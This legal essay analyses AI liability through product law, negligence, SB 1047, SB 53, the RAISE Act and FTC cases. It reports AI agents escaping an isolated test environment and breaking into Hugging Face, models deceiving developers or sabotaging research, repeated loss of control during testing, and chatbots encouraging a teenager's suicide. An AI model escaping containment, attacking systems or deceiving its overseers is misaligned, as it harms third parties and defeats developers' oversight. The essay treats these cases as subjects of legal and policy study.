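Courts have refused to hold the creators of novels, films and games liable as manufacturers when their works were blamed for deaths, and defenders of chatbots ask for the same free-speech protection. Opponents reply that an age check or a reporting button carries no message, so a court can require one without favouring any idea. This reply is convincing for about half of the items on Garcia's list. A rule against characters that express love to teenagers would restrict what the characters can say, even if it were called a design standard. The AI LEAD Act declares that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but that declaration would not bind a judge who disagreed.

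A chatbot doesn't have a fixed design like a toaster's, because its replies vary with each user and its developer keeps changing the model. The model may also behave in ways the developer didn't expect. A court can still examine the developer's choices, including the model's training data, tests and instructions. Engineers can also run the old version and a safer one on the same 10,000 conversations and count the dangerous replies from each. The AI LEAD Act's definition of "design" includes training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors". In the EU, a manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that appeared after release, but not if the defect came from software or missing safety updates under its control.

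EU law still gives a company a defence against liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, either at release or while the product remained under its control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps that control, so it has to go on looking for faults. Member states may withdraw the defence for some products. If they do not, victims of the least predictable AI failures could go without compensation.

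A chatbot's maker can object that the user misused it. Character.AI's users could write their own characters, Sewell had recovered a phone that his parents had taken away, and some users of other chatbots deliberately defeat the safeguards. Product law has long required manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a child climbing on an oven door, and both the directive and the AI LEAD Act take a similar view. The EU goes further by requiring the manufacturer to compensate the victim in full even when someone else is also at fault, such as a criminal who exploits a defect, although the victim's own fault can reduce the compensation. The objection is stronger when a determined adult has spent hours getting round safeguards that work for nearly everyone else, because it is hard to call that product defective.

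A pedestrian hit by a defective car can sue its maker, and a person injured by someone whom a chatbot encouraged could try the same argument. The consumer-expectation test fits such cases badly because users have few expectations about how a chatbot will affect strangers. Weighing risks against benefits works better because a court can count harm to anyone. The larger obstacle is proving that the chatbot caused the injury, as in Florida's negligence claim over the university shooting. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for such third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

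Europe's directive also protects bystanders, but only individuals can claim under it. A company cannot claim if an AI agent breaks into its systems, and an individual cannot claim for damaged property used exclusively for work.

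## Negligence and California's vetoed safety bill

Product law applies only to what a company sells or distributes, so it does not cover a model stolen from a developer's servers or one that does damage while its developer is still testing it. Negligence law can cover both, because it rests on a duty of reasonable care that applies to almost everything people do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have turned that duty into specific rules for the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

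### What a plaintiff must prove

A negligence claim requires a duty, a breach of it, a causal link, foreseeable harm and a loss.

California law makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", a rule the state Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of SB 1047. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, an AI developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, customers or not. The duty can include guarding against other people's crimes. After a man died in the anthrax attacks of 2001, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax must take care to prevent its theft. A similar ruling on AI would let victims sue a developer that had stored its model weights carelessly.

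To decide whether there was a breach, California jurors ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation.

Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its chatbot then recommends a fatal dose of a drug to a user. To prove causation, the user's family must show that the advice led to the death and that the test would have prevented it, for example because the developer would have found the fault and delayed the release.

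The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person could have anticipated. If a criminal misuses a model in a way nobody could have expected, the developer is usually not liable.

Finally, a negligence claim normally requires physical injury or damage to property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the example of a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader. Under present law, a customer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent faces much the same obstacle in suing its developer.

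### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. The man employed to look after her had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether her owner had been careless to leave her unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under his formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

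B < P × L.

Keeping someone aboard during working hours was a small burden compared with the risk of a barge drifting through a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that recommends drug doses in hospitals. A further round of testing would cost $2 million. Without it, there is a 1% chance of a fault that would injure patients across the country, at a total cost of $500 million. The expected loss is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is more than the tests would cost, so the company should run them.

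This calculation assumes the tests would certainly catch the fault. If they would only cut the risk from 1% to 0.7%, they would save an expected $1.5 million, and the company could reasonably skip them. The answer also depends heavily on P. The tests are worth their cost only if they reduce the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points. Two honest engineers could easily disagree by that much about a fault that has never occurred, whereas an insurer could have looked up how often barge moorings fail.

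Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction does not mention cost or probability, so the formula is better understood as an explanation of reasonable care than as a procedure that courts follow.

### How custom becomes evidence

When nobody can calculate the risk, lawyers often point to what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat failing to follow an industry's safety standards or customs as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a safety statute can be conclusive evidence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Complying with the rules helps a defendant but usually does not guarantee success.

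Hand had given the reason in an earlier shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Both principles matter for AI. If most leading developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a company that does not will have trouble explaining why. A voluntary standard from a government body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can also serve as a benchmark for a company's conduct, as can its own published safety policy. A plaintiff who shows that a developer promised a test and then skipped it has useful evidence of breach. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and they are racing each other,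 so their common practices are weak evidence of what is safe.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version of State Senator Scott Wiener's bill required only reasonable care, which is already the standard in negligence law. An earlier draft, on the legislative tracking site LegiPlex, concerned whether developers could provide "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability. The change was a concession, because a careful developer can still fail to rule out danger.

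The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
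- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would be committing a serious crime.

The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training began, the bill would have required a developer to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but unlike a licensing system, it would not have required an official to approve the release.

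From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including the theft or escape of a model, to the attorney general. Staff who reported dangers would have been protected from retaliation.

The attorney general could have sued for damages or an injunction. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have claimed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been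 conclusive, which is how negligence law usually treats industry custom.

The table separates what follows from the negligence category from what does not.

| SB 1047 | Ordinary negligence law | Does it follow from negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Liability if an unreasonable risk causes injury | Yes, but the rule applies earlier |
| Written plan and recorded tests | Useful evidence, but no duty to write anything down | Partly |
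| Ability to shut a model down | Necessary only if a careful developer would have it | Partly |
| Yearly audits and 72-hour incident reports | No equivalent | No |
| Attorney general sues, possibly before any injury | The injured person sues afterwards | No |
| Only models costing over $100 million | Applies to everyone | No |

The bill took its standard of care from negligence, but most of its other provisions resemble pollution law, with its monitoring, reporting and public enforcement. It gave victims no new right to sue but left their existing claims intact.

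### The arguments and the veto

Supporters argued that waiting for a lawsuit was reckless when the first serious accident might kill thousands. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". Another supporter, the blogger thezvi, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill demanded little, since reasonable care was already the default standard in common law and companies training cheaper models had almost nothing to do. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits, mainly transparency and investment in reducing risk, probably outweighed its costs, but it worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting, according to Fortune (2024).

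OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Critics also worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, because the original developer would have had to consider what others might do with them. The bill partly addressed this concern by applying its shutdown rule only to copies the developer controlled, and by treating anyone who spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power in modifying a model as a developer in their own right. The concern was still reasonable, because a developer cannot restore safeguards that someone else has removed from a downloaded copy.

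In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

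Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and accepted that a state might have to act alone. His administration also recruited experts to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Newsom's point that cheaper models could also be dangerous is sound. A state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold from 2027, but changing the $100 million minimum would have taken another law. As techniques improved, dangerous models could have cost less than that. This supports covering more models, but he used it to justify vetoing the bill. His second objection, that the bill ignored how a model would be used, is weaker. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a homework assistant, so a rule based on intended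 use could miss the harms the bill was meant to prevent. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025.

### The case for negligence

In an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding frontier developers liable. The scholars he argues against mostly prefer other rules.

He argues that a general-purpose technology needs an equally general legal duty. The same model can write software, advise patients and run an online business, and it can do harm before its developer has sold it to anyone. Negligence covers careless storage, internal use, open release and customised versions without a separate rule for each.

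He also argues that under negligence, benefits count as well as harms. Suppose a developer must decide how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If it had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it would be tempted to refuse nearly all such questions, including those from worried parents. A developer that pays only for unjustified decisions has more reason to answer.

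This argument is persuasive for everyday information, where refusing also does harm. It is less so for rare and terrible harms, because a company can easily describe the benefits of a release and has a strong incentive to play down a risk that nobody can measure.

He qualifies his defence partly because negligence does not cover the victim of the fraudulent sales agent. He proposes a new duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. The victim would still have to show that the developer was careless. He argues that this would be a modest step for judges, and cites a New York ruling that let a claim proceed against an investment bank accused of failing to supervise a fraudulent employee. The comparison is reasonable, but the bank allegedly had warning signs about a particular employee, while a developer may know only that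 its models sometimes deceive people in tests.

### No settled standard of care

In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask too narrow a question in AI cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil predicts that they will similarly check whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

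Ramakrishnan replies that courts in negligence cases sometimes do consider whether a product should have been sold at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He thinks jurors would have little sympathy for a developer that released a dangerous model because it had no way to make the model safer.

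He is right that the law allows the question. But the drug company's decision could be compared with clinical data and regulators' findings, and a jury considering a new AI model may have neither. The standard will also take time to develop, because courts have decided few cases about general-purpose AI, lawsuits can last for years, and most settle, as *Garcia* did, without setting a precedent. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring companies to publish redacted safety plans that a court could compare.

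### Proof inside the company

Pre-trial discovery can give a plaintiff the developer's test results and internal warnings, but an expert has to explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies, and may still have friends there or own shares. Organisations that test models also depend on the companies for access, which gives testers a reason not to testify against the companies.

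He proposes a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine. If a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that fact alone, without expert testimony. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that normally results from negligence.

His proposal would help families like Adam Raine's. OpenAI says in its response to their lawsuit that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including tests related to mental health, and under the stronger version it would have to persuade a jury of that. The doctrine would do less for victims of misuse, because a model that writes an attack program for a criminal has done what its user asked and may not have malfunctioned in any obvious sense. Two of the three main kinds of critical harm in SB 1047, weapons and cyberattacks, would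 often involve such a user.

The causal link can be just as hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login a criminal has stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Judges sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a government hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court let the trial judge infer that the overdose caused her disease, reasoning that overdoses are wrong because they raise the risk of such harm. The same reasoning could help a plaintiff who knows which model was involved but cannot prove that a skipped test would have changed the outcome. It cannot help someone who doesn't know which company to sue, but SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it.

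### Behaviour that nobody expected

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a user who tells a model to make money, and the model then hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this. In a similar story, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI most. But a victim would have to sue the user or the developer and show that the harm was foreseeable.

Weil has argued that current science can neither predict nor prevent some failures of advanced AI, so a court could not identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a system despite that uncertainty can itself be careless. He found no case in which an AI company had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Companies have instead said that they took reasonable precautions, probably because admitting that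 they had released something they did not understand would invite punitive damages.

The legal test for foreseeability also favours plaintiffs here, because they normally need to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Developers have published so many warnings about deception, hacking and biological weapons that they would struggle to argue such harms were unforeseeable. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

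Foreseeability is a flexible idea, and judges sometimes use it to limit liability that seems unfair or too large. Courts have also protected gun manufacturers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States could well reach opposite conclusions about AI.

### The incentive not to investigate

If a developer looks for dangers, finds one and releases the model anyway, a plaintiff can use its report to prove that it knew. A developer that never looks may still lose, but the plaintiff has less evidence to show the jury. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious flaw in every form of liability, and an especially worrying one for AI, because the companies themselves are the main source of knowledge about its risks. If jurors blame untested releases as heavily as Carro and Lagnado's participants did, ignorance will protect companies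 less than they might hope, but they will still benefit from having no damaging report.

He suggests that legislators could impose extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or to hire independent experts to look for it. He does not think this would be enough, partly because a large enough loss would leave any company unable to pay the damages. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent parties the power to check.

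Ramakrishnan has changed his mind. Five days before Newsom's veto, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now writes that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". SB 1047's tests, audits and incident reports would have met much of his new demand, although the companies would have hired their own auditors, as Facebook did.

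## Fraud and false claims about AI

A victim who cannot prove that an AI company was careless may still be able to prove that it lied. The evidence is often an advertisement or a published policy, so nobody has to explain to a jury how a model works. A regulator can also act on a false claim before the product injures anyone. But selling a dangerous system is not deception if the seller describes it accurately.

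### Fraud and deceptive practices

Common-law fraud requires a false statement about something important, reliance on it and a loss, as Florida's Count IX illustrates. In most US states, the reliance must also have been reasonable, and the plaintiff must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was, and meant the plaintiff to act on it.

The hardest part of a fraud case is usually proving what the defendant knew. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. It still needed official consent, which the directors took for granted and largely failed to get. When the company collapsed, an investor sued them. The House of Lords ruled in the directors' favour because an honest belief is not fraud, even if it is careless. AI executives who sincerely believe that a badly tested model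 is safe would have the same defence.

Fraud fits even less well when an AI system makes the false statement. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's rules did not allow this, but nobody at the airline had decided to mislead him. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness rather than a knowing lie.

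The FTC's task is easier, as its privacy cases showed. It only has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices, and it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The agency also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so an untested claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true.

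Suppose a company advertises a tutoring chatbot that "detects 99% of messages about self-harm" but has never measured this. A bereaved mother who sues for fraud has to show that the company knew the figure was invented or didn't care whether it was true, that she let her child use the chatbot because of it, and that the missed messages led to the child's death. The FTC has to show only that the company advertised the figure without testing it. However, the mother cannot bring the FTC's case herself, and she may receive nothing from it.

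### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", according to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The company said its "AI lawyer" could draft "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, prepare complaints for small claims court and challenge speeding tickets.

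The FTC mainly charged that DoNotPay had no evidence for comparing its service to a lawyer. According to the complaint, the company never tested whether its documents and advice matched a human lawyer's, or employed lawyers to check them (FTC). The agency therefore did not have to find a customer who had lost a case because of a bad document.

The FTC also alleged that two specific claims by DoNotPay were false or misleading. The company said it could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only the owner's email address. According to the FTC's letters to people who commented on the settlement, DoNotPay also said that a general subscription included features that it lacked.

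DoNotPay settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order, which became final in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for consumer redress and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The company may no longer advertise that a service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

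The order closely matches the wrong because it restricts what DoNotPay can claim. Under these terms, the company could keep selling the same documents without improving them if it described them more modestly, but it would have to test its software before calling it a lawyer again. A ban on unsupported claims therefore acts before harm occurs when companies want to make strong claims about their products. The same principle would apply to a chatbot advertised as a therapist or doctor.

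### Deleting the model

When a company has trained a model on data it obtained by deception, a ban on further deception still lets it keep the model. The FTC has therefore also ordered companies to delete such models, which is a form of disgorgement.

The best-known example is the 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran the photo and video storage app Ever. Except in three US states and the European Union, Everalbum automatically turned on face recognition for mobile users and did not let them turn it off (FTC). It also promised to delete the files of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that Everalbum combined faces from the app with publicly available images to develop face recognition services.

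Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts, along with any models and algorithms it had developed from users' files (FTC). It also had to get users' express consent before using face recognition on their pictures. The FTC did not fine the company, so deletion was the main consequence.

Deleting the algorithms probably did Everalbum little harm. It had closed the Ever app in August 2020, five months before the FTC announced the settlement. The company, which by then sold face recognition under the name Paravision, said that its newest model did not use data from the app. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the company had to report on its compliance after a year, and the FTC promised to publish the report. Publishing it was useful, but a company's own report is weak evidence that no copies remain.

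Later orders extended the remedy. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 Ring, which makes home security cameras, had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. That year the FTC also accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models built from them, and could not use the technology for surveillance for five years.

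The Rite Aid case matters most for safety because the FTC relied mainly on unfairness rather than deception. Deletion can therefore be a remedy for a dangerous system as well as for deceptively obtained data.

Little public evidence shows that orders to delete AI models have changed how companies train them. These orders force a company to pay for training a replacement, which may be cheap for a small face recognition system but could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading language model. The threat should therefore deter developers of large models more. But a judge or agency would also hesitate longer before ordering the destruction of a product that millions of people use, especially if the unlawful data made up a tiny part of its training set.

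### California's SB 53

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), makes false statements about catastrophic risk a separate violation. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

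The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do in response, how they protect model weights from theft, and how they manage risks from models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

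Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to that office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

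Under SB 53, a company that finds its model can help a novice make a biological weapon faces no penalty for releasing it if the company publishes the finding and follows its own permissive framework. A company with a strict framework owes a penalty if it skips a test it had promised, even if the model it releases turns out to be harmless. SB 1047 would have covered the first company's release by banning releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature wrote in SB 53's statement of purpose that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but attached no penalty to that phrase.

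The first public accusation under California's AI safety law was that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's "high" cybersecurity risk level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards the framework required against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

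OpenAI's concession may not help it much, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not failure to follow a published framework, which is a separate violation. Other developers would be safer writing looser frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets". A company can amend its framework at any time if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

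Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and kept assessments of internal models out of public view. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

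Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener, who wrote the bill, considered this a mistake. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but that behaviour must also materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

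### New York's RAISE Act

New York first adopted a ban on deploying dangerous AI models, then replaced it with a rule against false statements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

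Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026 that repealed all of this. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces it with a close copy of SB 53 that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | No | Yes | No |
| Forbidden statements | Materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and in good faith | Knowingly false or materially misleading, in or about required documents | Same as SB 53 |
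| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction against the developer | No | Yes | No |

The amendment strengthened the law's provisions on false statements, although it weakened those on danger. The December version prohibited only knowing falsehoods, much as fraud law does, and only in or about the documents it required. The March version exempts a statement only if it is both sincere and reasonable, so an executive's careless reassurance in an interview could break the law.

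New York went further than California by barring large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, and the law does not authorise the office to refuse it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety permit. The office can add reporting requirements, which may matter more than the statement.

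One argument for the amendment is that developers can follow similar rules in both states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting too. The other argument is that officials can check whether a company kept its word more easily than whether a risk was unreasonable. But that is a poor reason to drop the ban on dangerous releases, since New York could have kept the ban and still required companies to keep their word.

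### The 2026 subpoenas

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can use before deciding whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

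The list suggests a deception case. The FTC could compare the promises in a company's marketing materials and policies with its incident records, as it once compared privacy policies with the sale of customer data. It could also argue that releasing or testing unsafe models is unfair. Unfairness covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury, so in principle the agency would not have to wait for the injury. But the practice must threaten consumers, and in the incidents that prompted the inquiry, models mostly attacked companies' computer systems. The harm to Hugging Face also did not result from believing an OpenAI advertisement.

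On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as well. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. It had also warned them to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. The demands are weak evidence of disproportionate scrutiny, since OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, but an agency with such broad discretion can choose its targets for political reasons.

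If the FTC finds violations, it will probably seek an order like its 2012 order against Facebook, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act.

### Silence and candour

A rule that bans only deception rewards companies that promise nothing, as it did with privacy policies. Vague promises are nearly as safe, because courts treat boasts such as "we put safety first" as "puffery" that no reasonable person relies on. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the related objection that the law's ban on misleading statements encourages AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

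The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. An executive who publicly estimates the chance of human extinction gains no legal protection from it, and Florida has already used Altman's warnings against him as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous. SB 53's exemption should protect a sincere and reasonable warning, but a cautious lawyer may still advise saying nothing. The rule also discourages false reassurance, which is at least as dangerous as silence. A company is safer saying "our tests found no serious help with biological weapons" than "our model cannot help anyone build one", and the first statement is also more informative.

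Mandatory disclosure removes much of the reward for silence. A large developer in California must publish a framework and the results of its assessments, whereas a website in 1998 could operate without a privacy policy. US securities law has long worked this way. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, must disclose its material risks, and investors can sue over a misleading omission in the registration documents without proving intent. But they can recover only their losses on the shares, so the rule provides no remedy for people injured by the company's model.

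Disclosure rules still leave companies with a reason not to learn about their systems' risks. SB 53 requires a company to publish the assessments it carries out under its own framework, so a company whose framework includes few tests has little to disclose. Companies may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. A legislature could specify which tests companies must run, but it would then be regulating danger and would need the technical standards that Ramakrishnan and others say are missing.

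Published frameworks can still help plaintiffs in negligence cases by showing which companies skip tests that others run, but only after someone has been harmed. If a company accurately reports a danger beforehand, as OpenAI did with biological threats in June 2026, and follows its own framework, SB 53 gives California no grounds to stop the model's release.

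## Public nuisance and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

A company that describes a danger honestly is unlikely to be liable for fraud, but it can still be sued for public nuisance, which concerns the danger itself. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance over a cyberattack by its AI agents.

In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to Zick's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*.

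### California's two claims

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the remedies in its title. Bonta relied on two broad laws that long predate the AI industry because SB 53 did not cover the break-in.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. As part of this claim, the state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by repeatedly giving assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

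A judge can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the judge counts violations. OpenAI's statements about safety could cost it far more than the attack. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each occasion were a violation, the maximum penalty would be a little over $200,000. If a safety promise misled a million Californians and the judge counted each of them as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. California courts have counted large numbers of violations in marketing cases, and in 2022 an appeals court approved penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

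The second claim is public nuisance. California law defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that OpenAI's interference with the public's rights was substantial and unreasonable. A judge could then order abatement.

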